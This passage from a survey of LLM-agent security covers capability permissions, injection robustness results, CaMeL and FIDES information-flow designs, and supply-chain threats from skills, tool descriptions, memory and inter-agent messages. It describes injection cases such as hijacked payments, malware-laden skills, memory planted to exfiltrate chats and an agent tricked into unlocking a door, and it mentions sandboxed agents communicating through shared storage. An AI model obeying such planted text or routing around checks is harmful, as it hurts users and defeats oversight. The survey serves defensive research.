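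To measure the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to reread a file after the subtask had ended. In six further cases, a live model read hostile text containing instructions to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the project's version history or send network traffic. PORTICO blocked all ten rereads and all six actions, while the other version allowed them all.

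These results follow almost directly from the design. They confirm that withdrawal works, but they don't show how often attackers would exploit leftover permissions, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present them as attack rates. A separate test put forbidden files within the agent's reach. The agent broke the contract in 82% of runs with a fixed allowlist, 86% with an ordinary sandbox, and none with PORTICO. PORTICO's rules and the scoring both came from that contract, so this mostly shows that PORTICO enforced the rules it was given.

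The reduction in task completion is clearer. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for the allowlist and the sandbox. When agents couldn't request extra access, the rate fell to 21%. In another set of tests on real projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had ended a permission too early and provided no trusted way to renew it.

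### What capabilities leave unsolved

A capability doesn't stop an agent from misusing a right that its task requires, for example by entering the wrong amount in a spreadsheet it is allowed to edit. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe a more serious case, in which an injected transaction record gives an attacker's account as the recipient of a payment. A token that permits payments would permit this one too, so they conclude that limited tokens aren't enough. AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from, and rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text.

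With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against AgentCap on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, a second benchmark of injected instructions. Both tests covered the whole system, including the check on arguments, so they don't show how much protection the tokens provide alone. A design that relied only on capabilities would name the recipient in the token, for example by granting a right to pay one supplier up to $1,240. An injection could then trigger the payment too early but couldn't redirect it.

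Someone still has to decide which capabilities to give the agent. If the bookkeeper gives it a capability to her whole mailbox, it can read all 12,000 messages again. PORTICO doesn't catch such mistakes either, and it granted access to the wrong file when Santos-Grueiro deliberately put that file in a contract. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy in advance for dangerous combinations, such as a capability to read the payroll together with one to send email.

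Even a sensible choice of permissions may allow harmless actions that nobody requested. Rashidi found that none of the access-control and capability papers in the review, including PORTICO's, addressed such actions. Withdrawing permissions early would prevent some of them, but not those that use a permission the current step needs.

Many services make narrow capabilities difficult because they issue keys for whole accounts. A runtime can keep the account-wide key in a forwarder, much as a credential broker does, and give the agent a capability that reaches only one message through it. The forwarder is then a deputy with broad authority, so it belongs in the trusted computing base. It should accept only references that it issued, never a message name that the agent supplies.

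### The published replies, and how far they apply to agents

Capability researchers have answered several older criticisms. Miller and colleagues reply to three:

- **Access lists and capabilities are equivalent, because both record the same table of users, resources and rights.** The reply is that a table shows permissions at one moment but not how they change. It also ignores how programs name resources, which is where the confused deputy arises.
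- **Nobody can stop capabilities from spreading.** In the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to another program that it can already reach, so isolating a group of programs confines their capabilities too.
- **Nobody can take a capability back.** A forwarder makes the capability useless, which has the same effect.

The second criticism dates to 1984, when Boebert argued that a program with low clearance could store its capability for writing to a public file inside that file. A program with high clearance could then read the capability and use it to copy secrets into the file. The reply is that nearly all capability systems handle data and capabilities separately, so permission to read a file's data doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it.

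This reply is weaker for agents that carry tokens, because a token is text. An agent could write one into a shared spreadsheet, and another agent could read and use it. Miller and colleagues accept that the second and third criticisms hold for capabilities that behave like copyable keys. Tying tokens to one agent, as AgentCap does, or keeping the real permissions in the runtime's records, as PORTICO does, restores much of the protection.

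Hardy feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but he found that his capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He also warned that combining the two approaches sometimes produced the disadvantages of both. Capsicum's results suggest that combining them gradually can work, at least where a program gives up all its ordinary authority before it handles untrusted data. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes some of the remaining resistance to capabilities to academic tribalism and some to engineers' often healthy wariness of new ideas.

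The hardest problem for agents is that a program with several capabilities can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to trying every key on a ring until one opens the door. They advise recording the purpose of each capability when it is received and using it only for that purpose. Hardy's compiler could do this reliably, because its code for writing statistics would always use the same capability.

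A language model has no such fixed connection between a capability and its purpose. It chooses which capability to use after reading everything in its context, including the supplier's email. Suppose the agent can write to both the expenses spreadsheet and a list of suppliers' bank details. The email can't make it open the payroll, for which it has no capability, but could lead it to change the bank details. Ordinary code can prevent this by controlling which capability each step receives. While recording the invoice, the agent would have only the capability for the expenses spreadsheet, so the email could influence what it writes but not where.

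## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Permissions and capabilities limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking. Once the supplier's email is in the model's context, it can affect every later choice. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in such text, or they can build the runtime so that the model choosing the actions never receives it.

### Why instructions and data mix

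A language model receives its whole context as one stream of tokens, including any markers that the runtime puts around untrusted text, such as an email. Only training determines how reliably the model treats the marked text as data rather than instructions.

Prepared statements in databases and non-executable memory in processors work because their designers could define in advance what counts as an instruction. In ordinary language, what counts as an instruction depends on the situation. "Please pay by Friday" in an email is information if a bookkeeper asked the agent for a summary, but closer to an instruction if she asked it to deal with the email.

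Agents also have to act on some of what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following links on a webpage. A rule that agents must never follow instructions in outside text would block both.

Training can make the markers more effective. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes small models trained to follow only text that a special block marks as an instruction. The share of indirect attacks they resisted rose from 2.8% to 84.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 0.7% to 79.8% for one with 8 billion. About 15 to 20% of the attacks still worked, whereas a correctly used prepared statement blocks all SQL injection.

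### The case for more robust models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so most real attackers would find it harder to succeed.

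OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had trained against defenders as they improved. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that less than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in scenarios kept out of training. They also replayed the human attacks from the competition, and none worked.

Robust models are also practical because they need no labels or new architecture, and the agent can still change its plan when it learns something.

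### Attackers who adapt

Replaying old attacks doesn't show how well a defense would hold up against an attacker who can observe it and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Attacks on most of the defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

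Newer models show a similar gap. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) compares an automated attacker with the human competitors, and *SIR* (2026) uses an attacker that learns from its failures to test agents that operate a computer through its screen.

| Source | Target | Success of fixed or human attacks | Success of the adaptive or automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defenses that mark or repeat trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
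| *Agent Against Agent* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 28.6% |
| *SIR* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| *SIR* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| *SIR* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

The human figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an average over all participants, including beginners, so it understates what a skilled person could do. Claude Opus 4.5 was more resistant, and the automated attacker succeeded against it in only 4.8% of the competition's scenarios, even with ten attempts at each.

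The most recent test, Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gave a group of cooperating attack agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three models with downloadable weights held out in only 1%. The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability, as Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in every scenario when older Gemini models ran the attack.

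The test was harsh in some ways, so its results don't show how often a real attack would succeed. The attackers only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the task, which meant the test didn't measure whether a model would recognize a dangerous one. Google had also switched off the defenses that normally surround Gemini.

They also measure something different from the competition. The competition's 0.5% is a share of attempts, whereas Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as lost if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

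1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a supplier who sent the bookkeeper 200 strange emails would probably attract attention. But an attacker who can practice on another copy of the same agent may need to send only one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses inside the model. Nobody has proved this, and robustness has clearly improved, but Wallace and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend against relying on hardened models alone. A low attack success rate is valuable when a mistake does little harm, but it is a weak basis for giving an agent access to payroll.

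### The invoice task in CaMeL

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. One plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's three main parts: a planner that writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a reader that extracts information, and an interpreter that runs the program and calls the tools.

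The planner receives the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools. For the invoice task, it might write this:

```
message = find_mail(folder="Invoices", received="today")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", message, answer="number")
write_cell(file="expenses", column="Amount", value=amount)
```

The interpreter then does the following:

1. It calls the mail tool and stores the supplier's email in `message`, with a label recording that the text came from the supplier. The planner doesn't see the text.
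2. It gives the email and the question to the reader, which returns 1,240.
3. It stores 1,240 in `amount` with the email's label, because the number came from the email.
4. Before writing to the spreadsheet, it runs a policy, which is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels.
5. If the policy allows the call, it writes the number.

A policy for this tool might treat the arguments differently:

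| Argument | Value | Where it came from | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | expenses | The bookkeeper's request | The bookkeeper must have chosen it |
| Column | Amount | The bookkeeper's request | The bookkeeper must have chosen it |
| Value | 1,240 | The supplier's email | Any source, if it is a number |

Suppose the email also tells the agent to send the payroll to the supplier. This instruction may completely fool the reader, but the reader can only return an answer, and the interpreter expects a number. The program has no step that opens the payroll or sends mail, and the planner wrote the whole program before the email was opened.

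### Why the split also needs labels

A fixed program doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to answer a supplier's question using her private notes. The program reads the email and the notes, has the reader draft a reply, and sends it. An injection can make the reader copy the private notes into the draft, and the program then sends them without deviating from its plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that the split alone doesn't prevent this leak.

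The interpreter labels the notes as private, along with anything the reader writes after seeing them, and the policy blocks sending that text to an outsider. The policy also blocks a harmless reply drafted from the same notes, because the label doesn't show which parts of them the reader used.

Labels protect the choice of recipient in a similar way. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the reader takes an email address from an untrusted message, and the address keeps its untrusted label. A policy can therefore block sending a confidential file to that address, even though the plan included sending a file.

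A program's choice of steps can still leak information. If it sends one standard message when the notes mention a discount and another when they don't, the recipient learns about the discount, though neither message contains text from the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by labeling whatever depends on such a choice. Refusals can also leak information, because an attacker who sees the arguments of a refused call may learn what was in the notes. Error messages visible to outsiders should therefore name only the tool.

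### What CaMeL achieved in tests

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and performed comparably on ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

A newer study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), found a larger drop in performance when it tested CaMeL with five models in multi-agent systems. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format, which a developer would need to do once for each set of tools.

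They also ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent passed outside text to another as an instruction (see the next section). The researchers' successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it, but it lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

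The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies in these security tests, so the results cover only its protection of the plan, not of the data. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which suggests that the benchmark's fixed attacks are now too easy for some leading models. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than these results, because it rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones that nobody has tried yet.

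*CaMeLoT*, another 2026 successor to CaMeL, verifies a program before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies when the program reaches each tool call. CaMeLoT does this with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

### FIDES, a planner that works step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies labels to an agent that chooses one action at a time. FIDES hides only what would lower the trust level of the context. If the mail tool returns a reliable date and an untrusted message, the planner receives the date, along with a variable name in place of the message.

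The planner can pass the variable to a tool, ask a separate reader about it, or open it. Opening it exposes the planner to the supplier's text, so FIDES marks the whole context as untrusted. The policy then blocks consequential actions, such as payments. Another rule lets information leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates come from runs without attacks, and the averages weight the four areas equally.

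| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three successful attacks.

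FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent in the first row. Costa and colleagues emphasize that it completed 8% more than a basic planner, which also has label checks (last two rows). With the reasoning model o1, its lead over that planner grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 handled variables better. Both models are now old. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models, which suggests that current models would do better with FIDES too.

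FIDES also takes longer and uses more tokens, because each question to the reader requires an extra model call. Costa and colleagues did not optimize this, but they suggest combining several questions in one call.

### How labels spread

Because a model mixes its inputs, its output has to carry all their labels. For inputs labeled A and B, that is

A ∪ B

This applies when a label lists sources. When a label lists the people allowed to read something, the output's label is the intersection of the input labels, because anyone who reads the output must be allowed to read every input.

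The rule is safe, but it can quickly make labels useless. Suppose an ordinary agent that keeps everything in one context has to record an invoice in euros under the right department and thank the supplier. Let B stand for the bookkeeper's request, S for the supplier's email, W for a website with exchange rates and P for the payroll file.

| Step | What the agent reads | What the model then writes | Label |
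|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email | The amount in euros | {B} ∪ {S} = {B, S} |
| 2 | The website | The amount in dollars | {B, S} ∪ {W} = {B, S, W} |
| 3 | The payroll, to find the department | The spreadsheet row and a thank-you note | {B, S, W} ∪ {P} = {B, S, W, P} |

After the third step, everything the model writes carries all four labels, even a date it copies unchanged from the request. Researchers call this label explosion. A rule against sending payroll data to suppliers now blocks the thank-you note, and a rule against payments influenced by outsiders blocks every payment.

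**Finer labels** keep sources apart for longer. FIDES can label single fields of a tool's result, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labeling web text by the site it came from. In the example, a separate reader could find the department and store it in a variable. If the email and the website's text also stayed in variables, the planner could write the thank-you note with only the label {B}. This stops working once two texts enter the same model call, because nobody has a reliable way to tell which one a given word came from.

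**Controlled exceptions** let a policy override a label for a stated purpose. Declassification releases particular sensitive information, and endorsement treats particular untrusted data as trusted. FIDES's design can base an exception on how much an answer could reveal. A choice among n options carries at most

log₂ n bits

so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and a choice among four departments carries 2, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy might therefore accept the department's name from the payroll but refuse a sentence about it. Small answers can add up, however, and a single bit matters a great deal if the question is whether to pay. The AgentDojo tests didn't include these restricted answers, so the results above don't show how well they work.

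A digital signature can also support an exception, such as one for documentation from a known software company. The signature proves where the text came from but not that the text is safe.

**Measuring influence** means removing an input and checking whether the output changes. If the thank-you note stays the same without the payroll, the runtime could drop the P label from the note. Costa and colleagues describe a stronger version by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the inputs that matter and then generates the answer again from only those. The new answer has narrower labels because the model wrote it without the other texts.

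Removing inputs one at a time can give misleading results. If the email and its attachment both give the amount as 1,240, removing either one changes nothing, so the test would wrongly show that neither had any influence. Removing inputs in combination would catch this but requires many more model runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists such measurements as a direction for research, along with labels that express degrees of influence and studies of how information moves inside the model.

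### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works only if the planner can write it before seeing the data. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the set of possible data and T(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task meets this condition if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turns out to be. Recording today's invoice qualifies because the steps are the same for any amount, but "Do what the supplier's letter asks" doesn't, because the steps depend on what the letter says.

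By one classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on the data the agent reads, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. In many of the banking failures, the policy worked as intended. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocked this because the file was untrusted and it could not distinguish the request from an attack.

A CaMeL plan is a program, so it can include branches. It could look up an exchange rate if the invoice is in euros, for example, but only if the planner included that branch in advance. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the failed tasks under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent could have added a step after seeing the result of an earlier one.

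FIDES offers a partial workaround. If the bookkeeper wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her mail, the reader can return yes or no for whether an email contains one, and the planner can choose its next step from that one bit. A second query then extracts the date and time into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. A few prepared answers aren't enough for open-ended work such as coding, where the agent's next step often depends on details of an error message that nobody could have listed in advance.

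Giving the reader more control would make the agent more flexible but weaken the guarantee. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, states that the guarantee holds only if the reader controls no part of the plan. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that plan-first designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. The objection is fair for research or debugging, but less so for routine work such as entering invoices, where an unexpected step is more likely to be a mistake than a good idea. An operator could use a fixed plan for payments and rely on a robust model in a tight sandbox for open-ended work.

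### False data in a correct plan

Even perfectly separating instructions from data can't stop a supplier from giving a false amount. If the email says $2,140 instead of the agreed $1,240, the spreadsheet can still be wrong even when the program, the reader's answer and every label are correct. An injection can also make the spreadsheet wrong by causing the reader to report a number other than the invoice total or return an empty summary.

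This can also happen without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a similar machine or similar dates when they couldn't find the data requested. The program that requested the data kept running because the planner, which had written the program, never received the answer.

Labels show which numbers need checking, though not whether they are false. A policy could require the system to compare any amount from a supplier's email with the purchase order in the bookkeeper's own records, and to ask her about any difference. This check would catch the $2,140, but not an invoice for the agreed amount when the goods never arrived.

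## Trust among tools, skills, memory and other agents

The supplier's email clearly comes from outside, so a runtime can label it untrusted from the start. Other text reaches the model through the runtime's own components, and runtimes have often treated it as if the operator or the user had written it.

| Source of the text | Assumption about it | How the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| An installed skill | The operator approves of its instructions | A finance skill led users to malware |
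| An MCP server | A tool's description only explains the tool | Some descriptions contain instructions for the model |
| Long-term memory | Stored notes reflect the user's wishes | A webpage planted a lasting instruction in ChatGPT |
| Another agent session | The user typed the message | OpenClaw stored other agents' messages as the user's |

### Skills that speak for the operator

When OpenClaw starts a session, it copies the instructions of each loaded skill into the model's context. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw doesn't distinguish a stranger's instructions from the operator's own. It also installs skills without checking a signature or fingerprint, so it can't detect altered packages. A skill's instructions can tell the model to run shell commands, change files and make network requests, and no sandbox separates the skill from the part of OpenClaw that runs commands.

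One malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, was advertised as providing financial data. Its instructions listed a helper program as a prerequisite, but the program was malware. The agent passed the instructions on to the user as ordinary setup advice. Because the user, rather than the agent, installed the program, OpenClaw's command filter never checked the installation. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

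An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill that required the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks routine by itself, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instructions and the code together.

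Researchers have counted malicious skills in several ways:

| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, cited by Zhao and colleagues | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| The *MalSkills* study | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

These shares don't show a trend, because the studies used different registries and methods. They are also minimums. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases by hand but notes that its researchers had no time to review every skill their scanner flagged. They also counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name.

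A few publishers can be responsible for many malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early February analysts traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. To publish a skill on ClawHub, a user needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

### What scanners miss

OpenClaw began scanning every skill on ClawHub after VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. It blocks skills the scan identifies as malicious and repeats the scans daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The article warns that the scans can't catch carefully targeted prompt injections. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that say they check for malicious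 skills, including ClawHub.

Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners that cover ClawHub and found conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%).

Part of the difficulty is that most skills are harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested their own scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. On average it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and its overall accuracy of 85.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. If 1% of the skills in a registry are malicious, the share of flagged skills that deserve it is only

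(0.01 × 0.952) / (0.01 × 0.952 + 0.99 × 0.24) ≈ 4%

Harmless skills in a real registry may be easier to recognize than those in the test. Still, the calculation shows why the researchers added dynamic tests and manual review before calling a skill malicious.

### Honest skills with dangerous flaws

Skill authors who mean no harm also make mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for accidental flaws. A skill's author may have assumed that a person would choose the inputs the skill receives, but the agent often takes them from a webpage or an email.

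Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose outside packages they could identify used a version with a publicly known vulnerability. But the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer and more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which the agent's input could cause a command or code to run. They tried to exploit 22 of these in a sandbox and succeeded with 21.

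They then ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent that read hostile text. The attacker's command ran in 48.5% of cases, but almost always before the skill had started. The agent had copied the hostile text into a shell command, and the shell executed part of it. The text triggered a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases.

Li and colleagues conclude that runtimes should start a skill's program directly, with a fixed list of arguments, instead of passing its inputs through a shell. This change would prevent most of the successful attacks in the live test, even if no author fixed a skill. Suwansathit and colleagues suggested the same change for OpenClaw's approved commands.

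### Tool descriptions and tool names

An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the runtime puts these descriptions in the model's context. A description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. When a description contains malicious instructions, security researchers call the attack "tool poisoning".

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an example with two ride-hailing apps. One app's description included an instruction for the model to add $10 to the fare that the other app reported. An agent with both descriptions in one context added the $10, which made the dishonest app look cheaper by comparison.

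In a study that Rashidi summarizes, 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers showed signs of tool poisoning. Another study tested seven programs that connect to MCP servers and found that most didn't check tool descriptions for it. Rashidi adds that a program may check a tool's declared behavior only when it discovers the tool, then trust it on every later call.

As with a project's settings, a runtime can store a fingerprint of a tool's approved description and its inputs, and ask for approval again if either changes. But a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description, so the runtime also has to limit which data and services the tool can reach.

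A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with one of the same name. OpenClaw's chat adapters had a related flaw, in that they accepted display names as proof of identity. A safer runtime would identify each tool by its source and fingerprint, refuse duplicates, and use the name only as a label for people and the model.

### Memory that outlasts its source

ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts and preferences for later conversations. In an attack called SpAIware, a prompt injection in a webpage or document made ChatGPT's macOS app save a malicious instruction as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the conversation, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains.

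Closing the webpage didn't help, because the app now read the instruction from memory, which it treated as the user's own. The paper attributes the attack to three design decisions. The app let outside text change trusted memory, could contact any server at any time, and didn't stop private conversations from reaching untrusted servers. Blocking images from unapproved servers would have stopped that leak, but the planted instruction could still have influenced other actions.

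*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls, checks on what the agent retrieves and a record of where each entry came from. Suppose the supplier's email asks the bookkeeper's agent to remember a new bank account. If the agent's note keeps the email's label, a payment rule can block payments to that account next month until she confirms it. The rule depends on the label, so it won't work if the agent rewrites the email as a short "fact" and drops the label.

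Deleting a planted memory can also leave its content behind. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that many databases used for agent memory only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later. Summaries made from the entry may survive too, so a runtime needs to record which later notes depended on it.

### Messages between sessions

OpenClaw lets an agent in one session send a message to another session. Language model providers require conversations to alternate between user and assistant turns, so OpenClaw stored the incoming message as a user turn, without marking it as coming from another agent. An attacker who hijacked one session could therefore give instructions, with the apparent authority of the user, to any session that session was allowed to contact.

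The developers fixed this by storing the message's origin in a separate field, with three possible values: an outside user, another session, or the runtime itself. The message is still a user turn, so every provider accepts it. OpenClaw uses the new field in two ways:

- When it rebuilds the conversation for the model, it adds a short note before each message that came from another session.
- When it writes long-term memory, it skips those messages, so they can't return later as the user's instructions.

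Ordinary code enforces the memory rule whatever the model outputs, but the model can ignore the note. To protect actions in the same way, the permission check would also have to read the origin. It could then refuse, for example, a payment requested by another session.

The field is protected against forgery only if the runtime alone can set its value. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that nobody can forge it because OpenClaw accepts only the three permitted values, but an attacker who could write to the field could choose one of those values, "outside user".

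The three origins also don't record what influenced the sender. If the bookkeeper's mail agent reads the supplier's email and then messages her payment agent, the field shows that another session sent the message, but not that the supplier may have influenced it. The labels described in the previous section would have to travel with the message to preserve that information.

### When one agent acts for another

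*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents trust one another's requests, using AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to the whole group. In the test scenario, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does and unlocked the door when asked.

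Even a benign search agent made the same request after reading a webpage that contained a prompt injection. Ji and colleagues reproduced these attacks in the standard version of AutoGen and in a system where agents message each other directly, so the broadcasts weren't the cause. These demonstrations don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

The multi-agent tests of CaMeL in the previous section do give rates. The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL relied on the same mistake, in which one agent passed outside text to another as an instruction.

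Controls on messages cover only the routes that the designers know about. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service's storage, a route that no check on agent-to-agent messages would have covered.

### Signed, pinned and restricted skills

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends defending against marketplace attacks with signed packages, fixed versions and continuous monitoring. A signature shows who published a package and that nobody has changed it since, but the twelve accounts behind the February campaign could have signed their own malware. Signatures help more if the registry verifies publishers' identities or the operator accepts only publishers it already knows.

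Pinning means installing one exact version and refusing any other until someone reviews it. It helps against an author who publishes a harmless skill and changes it later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and then added code to steal credentials. One family had 1.7 million downloads. That figure may overstate the number of victims, since attackers in the February campaign inflated their download counts.

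An operator who had pinned the harmless version would have kept it, but pinning also preserves old flaws. Of the skills that Li and colleagues found using vulnerable packages, 78.3% were already vulnerable when published.

A pin also fails if the skill fetches part of its instructions from the internet. The security startup AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and AIR says it reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). After the marketplaces had reviewed the skill, AIR replaced the content behind a link in it (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). The package didn't have to change, so its fingerprint would still have matched. A runtime can prevent this by requiring each package to contain all its instructions and by treating anything a skill downloads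 as untrusted data.

Permissions for each skill would limit the damage if these checks fail. A skill that reads invoices needs neither the network nor the payroll folder. These limits are easy to enforce on a skill's own programs, which can run in a separate sandbox. They are harder to enforce on its instructions, because the model reads them along with the rest of its context and the runtime can't tell which skill led to a particular tool call. If two skills share a context, the safe choice is to allow only the actions that both are permitted to take, which may be too few for either to work. Giving each skill its own context avoids this problem.

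### IsolateGPT and separate contexts

IsolateGPT, which Wu, Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each third-party app its own model instance and context, called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right app. If the mail app needs the spreadsheet app, the exchange works like this:

1. The mail spoke tells the hub what kind of help it needs.
2. The hub finds a suitable app and supplies the required format for requests and replies.
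3. The mail spoke writes its request in that format, and the hub delivers it if the user agrees.
4. The spreadsheet spoke checks the format, does the work and returns a reply, which also needs the user's consent.

In the ride-hailing example, the dishonest app's description stays in its own spoke and can't change the other app's fare. Separate contexts also prevent accidental leaks. In another test, an ordinary agent gave a flight-booking app the medical details that the user had entered to see a doctor, while IsolateGPT asked for permission before sharing the user's data.

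Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, and every request carried a warning. The protection therefore depends on the user's answer, so users who approve requests out of habit would lose some of it. IsolateGPT performed as well as the ordinary agent on the researchers' functional tests and added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of queries.

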